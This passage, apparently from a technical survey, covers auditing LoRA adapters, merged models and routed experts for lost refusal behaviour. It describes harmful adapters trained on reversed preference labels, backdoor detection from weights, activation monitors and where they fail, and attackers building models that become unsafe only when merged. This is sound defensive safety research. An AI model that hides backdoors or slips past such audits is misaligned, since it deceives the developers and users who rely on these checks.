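Plain addition lowered the school maths score by 10.5 points, while half-strength addition barely lowered it. On Python, half strength still lowered the score by 6.7 points. None of the adapters clearly improved school maths on its own, so no loss was the best result anyone could reasonably expect on that test.

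Shrinking the adapters further had mixed effects. At a strength of 0.3, the Python score rose to 59.8, closer to the original, but the school maths score fell to 67.5, three points below the score at half strength. Some of this could be noise, since the standard error is about 1.3 points for school maths and nearly 4 for Python. Even so, these results are a reason to test several strengths instead of assuming that a lower strength is safer.

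These experiments measured abilities, not safety. Aharon and colleagues did not count refusals, and they say that a harmful adapter can pass both checks. With Alssum and colleagues' maths adapter, a model complied with two-thirds of harmful requests. That adapter would probably have passed, because it changed the model substantially and was used with the model it was made for.

### Reading an adapter's weights

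An auditor can examine an adapter's weight changes more closely. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested whether these changes show what the adapter was trained to do, without running the model.

Paul made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

- 10 healthy ones, trained on the answers that people had preferred in a public dataset
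- 8 trained with DPO on harmlessness comparisons with the labels reversed, so that the model learned to prefer the more harmful answer
- 6 trained the same way on reversed helpfulness comparisons
- 10 made without training, by writing a direction calculated from the model's activations straight into the adapter
- 4 left over from a pilot experiment

Each adapter changed two attention matrices in each of the model's 28 layers. For every changed matrix, Paul calculated the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the same strengths that determine its stable rank. Paul summarised this list, called the matrix's "spectrum", by its overall size and by its shape, for example whether one direction dominates. Paul also measured how closely the strongest directions matched those of an average healthy adapter, then trained a simple classifier to sort adapters using all these numbers.

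Paul reports accuracy as AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen bad adapter higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC was 1.00 both for telling healthy adapters from altered ones and for telling any two kinds apart. Direction was by far the most informative measurement. Size mostly reflected how long training lasted.

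The first of these results is weaker than it looks. All the healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning and none from DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognise DPO instead of harmful training. It might well have flagged a harmless DPO adapter.

Comparing reversed harmlessness with reversed helpfulness avoids this problem, because both used DPO with identical settings. But the test set contained only five adapters, and a random ranking would separate the two kinds perfectly at least one time in ten. Paul got better support from an analysis that didn't use the labels. He found the main axis along which the DPO adapters' weights differed, and it separated the two kinds perfectly.

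### From weights to harmful answers

Paul also tested the models on the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues. The attack success rate averaged 11.2% with the healthy adapters, 15.3% with the reversed-helpfulness ones and 26.6% with the reversed-harmlessness ones. Longer training on reversed harmlessness generally made the models comply more.

Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the attack success rate. This is useful but coarse, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between healthy adapters and the rest. The classifier gave both kinds of DPO adapter high scores, although only one kind was much more harmful. An auditor can therefore conclude from a high score that the training was unusual, but still needs a refusal test to determine whether it did damage.

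The method failed completely on unfamiliar adapters. Paul trained the classifier on DPO adapters and tested it on adapters made without training. The AUC was 0.00, meaning that the classifier rated every untrained adapter healthier than every DPO adapter. This was a harsh test, because the model produced only incoherent text with the untrained adapters. It still shows that a classifier can be confidently wrong about an adapter made by a method missing from its training data, and an auditor often doesn't know how a public adapter was made.

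The safety judge, Llama Guard, also misclassified the incoherent text. It labelled 99.4% of those answers unsafe, while GPT-4o rated none of the 300 it checked as harmful.

Other researchers have looked for backdoors, hidden triggers that switch off a model's refusals. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each adapter with 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices. Its classifier correctly classified every test adapter on three small models. Paul's result is a good reason to repeat that test on backdoors planted by other methods.

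Weight changes can be inspected even when a model was fine-tuned without an adapter. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and find the strongest directions of the difference, which often correspond to newly learned behaviours. Their monitor measures how closely the model's activations align with these directions while it runs, and flags values outside the usual range. The monitor caught 93% to 100% of backdoor uses in nine set-ups, with a false alarm rate below 1%, and it worked after full fine-tuning as well as LoRA.

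The same analysis showed that some public chat models had been trained on emoji use and on prompts for an image generator. An auditor can therefore apply it to a sequential checkpoint or a merged model, as long as the original weights are available. But Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on models with planted backdoors or deliberately erased knowledge. Gradual loss of refusal from harmless training may leave a much fainter trace, and the refusal-direction results described earlier are a reason not to judge safety by geometry alone.

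### What an auditor can do with each design

If a model starts to comply with a certain kind of harmful request, an auditor will want to know which part is responsible, whether removing it helps, and which tests to repeat after the repair.

| Design | Trace a behaviour to a part | Remove the part and retest | Log which part was active | Retest after changing one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential checkpoints | to a training step | easy only for the latest step | no | that checkpoint and all later ones |
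| Isolated adapters, one at a time | yes | yes | yes | that adapter |
| Merged weights | partly | yes, if the developer kept the parts | no | the whole merged model |
| Routed experts | partly | yes, sometimes after retraining the router | yes, for each token and layer | the whole model |

With isolated adapters, the auditor can check the log to see which adapter was loaded, then send the same request to the base model alone. If the base model refuses, the adapter is responsible. Replacing that adapter doesn't affect the others, so their test results remain valid. If the base model changes, every adapter needs testing again.

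Developers can audit sequential training one step at a time if they save every checkpoint. Comparing the checkpoints before and after a step shows exactly how that step changed refusal, but not what the same data would do elsewhere in the sequence. In the six-order experiment, training on the same science questions weakened Llama's refusals far more at the end of the sequence than at the start. Developers can also test the final checkpoint directly, and because it is the model users get, this leaves no untested combinations.

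In a merged model, all the parts affect every token, so there is nothing to log. The auditor can rebuild the merge without one part and compare the two models, as Cohere's staff did, but the result can be hard to interpret. In the earlier two-weight example, two skills together lowered the second weight from 1 to 0.3, below the 0.5 needed for refusal, but neither skill alone lowered it below 0.5. Removing either skill restores refusal, so each appears responsible for the whole failure under this test.

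Routed experts provide the most detailed logs, but not the clearest. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports that its router usually sends text to the matching expert, such as maths text to the maths expert. The router also often uses the general public expert and chooses different combinations in different layers. With four of eight experts active, each of the 32 layers has 70 possible combinations. A log shows which experts contributed, but the auditor has to switch experts off to find out which one mattered. Unchanged routing also doesn't prove that the model still refuses harmful requests.

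In FlexOlmo, a developer can remove an expert simply by deleting it and its row of numbers in the router. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. They didn't test refusal, and the router now sends some of the removed expert's text to other experts, so a developer should repeat the safety tests. Removal is harder in BAR because it averages some layers. Morrison and colleagues had to test the complete model after each upgrade to know that safety had held.

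### Why safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole

The most common reason is ordinary interference. Each part may weaken refusal too little to matter on its own, but together they may weaken it enough that the model fails to refuse harmful requests.

Merged adapters can interfere with each other even when all of them are relevant. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports tests of merging adapters that each store the contents of one document. The tests used one to five adapters, always exactly those needed for the question. Answers were best with one adapter and got steadily worse as the number grew.

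A safety adapter can suffer the same interference. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, trained one that made Llama-3-8B refuse 91.6% of harmful requests when used alone. They warn that merging a safety adapter into a model may not be enough where safety is critical, and recommend training the safety adapter first and then training a copy of it on each skill. This gives every skill adapter its own refusal training, but it is also a short sequence of fine-tuning, so learning the new skill can damage that refusal training.

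If the effects of the parts were additive, a developer could set a safety limit for each one. In the two-weight example, refusal still works if the weight drops by less than 0.5 in total, so ten skills that each lowered it by no more than 0.04 would be safe in any combination.

When adapters have real effects, merging them only sometimes produces the sum of those effects. In the tests by Aharon and colleagues, the four Llama adapters individually changed the school maths score by −4.7, −5.3, +1.6 and about −2.2 points. The total is −10.6, almost exactly the loss from merging them. On Mistral, two sound adapters changed the score by +2.9 and −13.3, a total of −10.4, but merging them lowered it by only 5.1 points. The loss can also exceed the total. Morrison and colleagues' safety and coding vectors together reduced science performance by more than the sum of their separate effects.

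The similarity of the parts being merged does not reliably predict interference either. *Mostly Reading* (2026) reports merging 200 pairs of adapters trained on different documents. Neither how much the documents differed in meaning nor the distance between the adapters' weights predicted the change in accuracy, with correlations no stronger than 0.016. The test measured only accuracy, but it gives little reason to expect that a quick comparison of weights would predict a loss of refusal.

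Testing adapters in pairs helps but isn't sufficient. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* that three adapters can conflict even if every pair looks safe. They also note that interference has a direction, so a safety adapter may harm a maths adapter more than the reverse. A developer therefore has to measure both refusal and skill after each merge.

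A similar problem arises when developers combine AI agents instead of weights. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden goal and still reach it together. The proof needs only a goal that requires two abilities at once and two agents that each have one of them. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. The cause differs from interference between weights, but in both cases the danger exists only in the combination, so testing the parts separately can't find it.

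*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also deliberately build models that appear safe individually but become unsafe when merged.

### How many combinations there are to test

If users can combine n adapters freely, each adapter is either in or out, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. Leaving out the case with no adapters gives

2ⁿ − 1

non-empty sets. For three adapters that is 7, for ten it is 1,023, and for twenty it is over a million. Running 240 harmful requests on every set of ten adapters would produce 245,520 answers to judge, before any tests of over-refusal or skill.

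That count applies when each adapter has one fixed strength. If users can also choose half strength, each adapter has three settings (off, half or full), and ten adapters give 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 combinations.

Testing only the largest set can miss a failure in a smaller set inside it. Suppose a third skill in the two-weight example raises the second weight by 0.3. With all three skills, that weight is 0.6 and the model refuses. Without the third skill, it falls to 0.3 and the model no longer refuses. The same could happen in practice if a user unloads a safety adapter that was compensating for damage from the others.

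Software engineers have long faced the same problem with features that work individually but fail together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes research on this problem and on testing methods that look for faults triggered by particular combinations. A developer could similarly test every set of up to three adapters. Ten adapters would require 175 tests (10 single adapters, 45 pairs and 120 triples) instead of the 1,023 needed to cover every possible set. This would miss failures that occur only when four or more adapters are combined.

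Developers can usually reduce testing by restricting which adapters users can combine. If they allow only one adapter at a time, ten adapters need ten rounds of tests. A published list of approved combinations needs one round per entry. A single fixed merge needs one round, repeated whenever any part changes.
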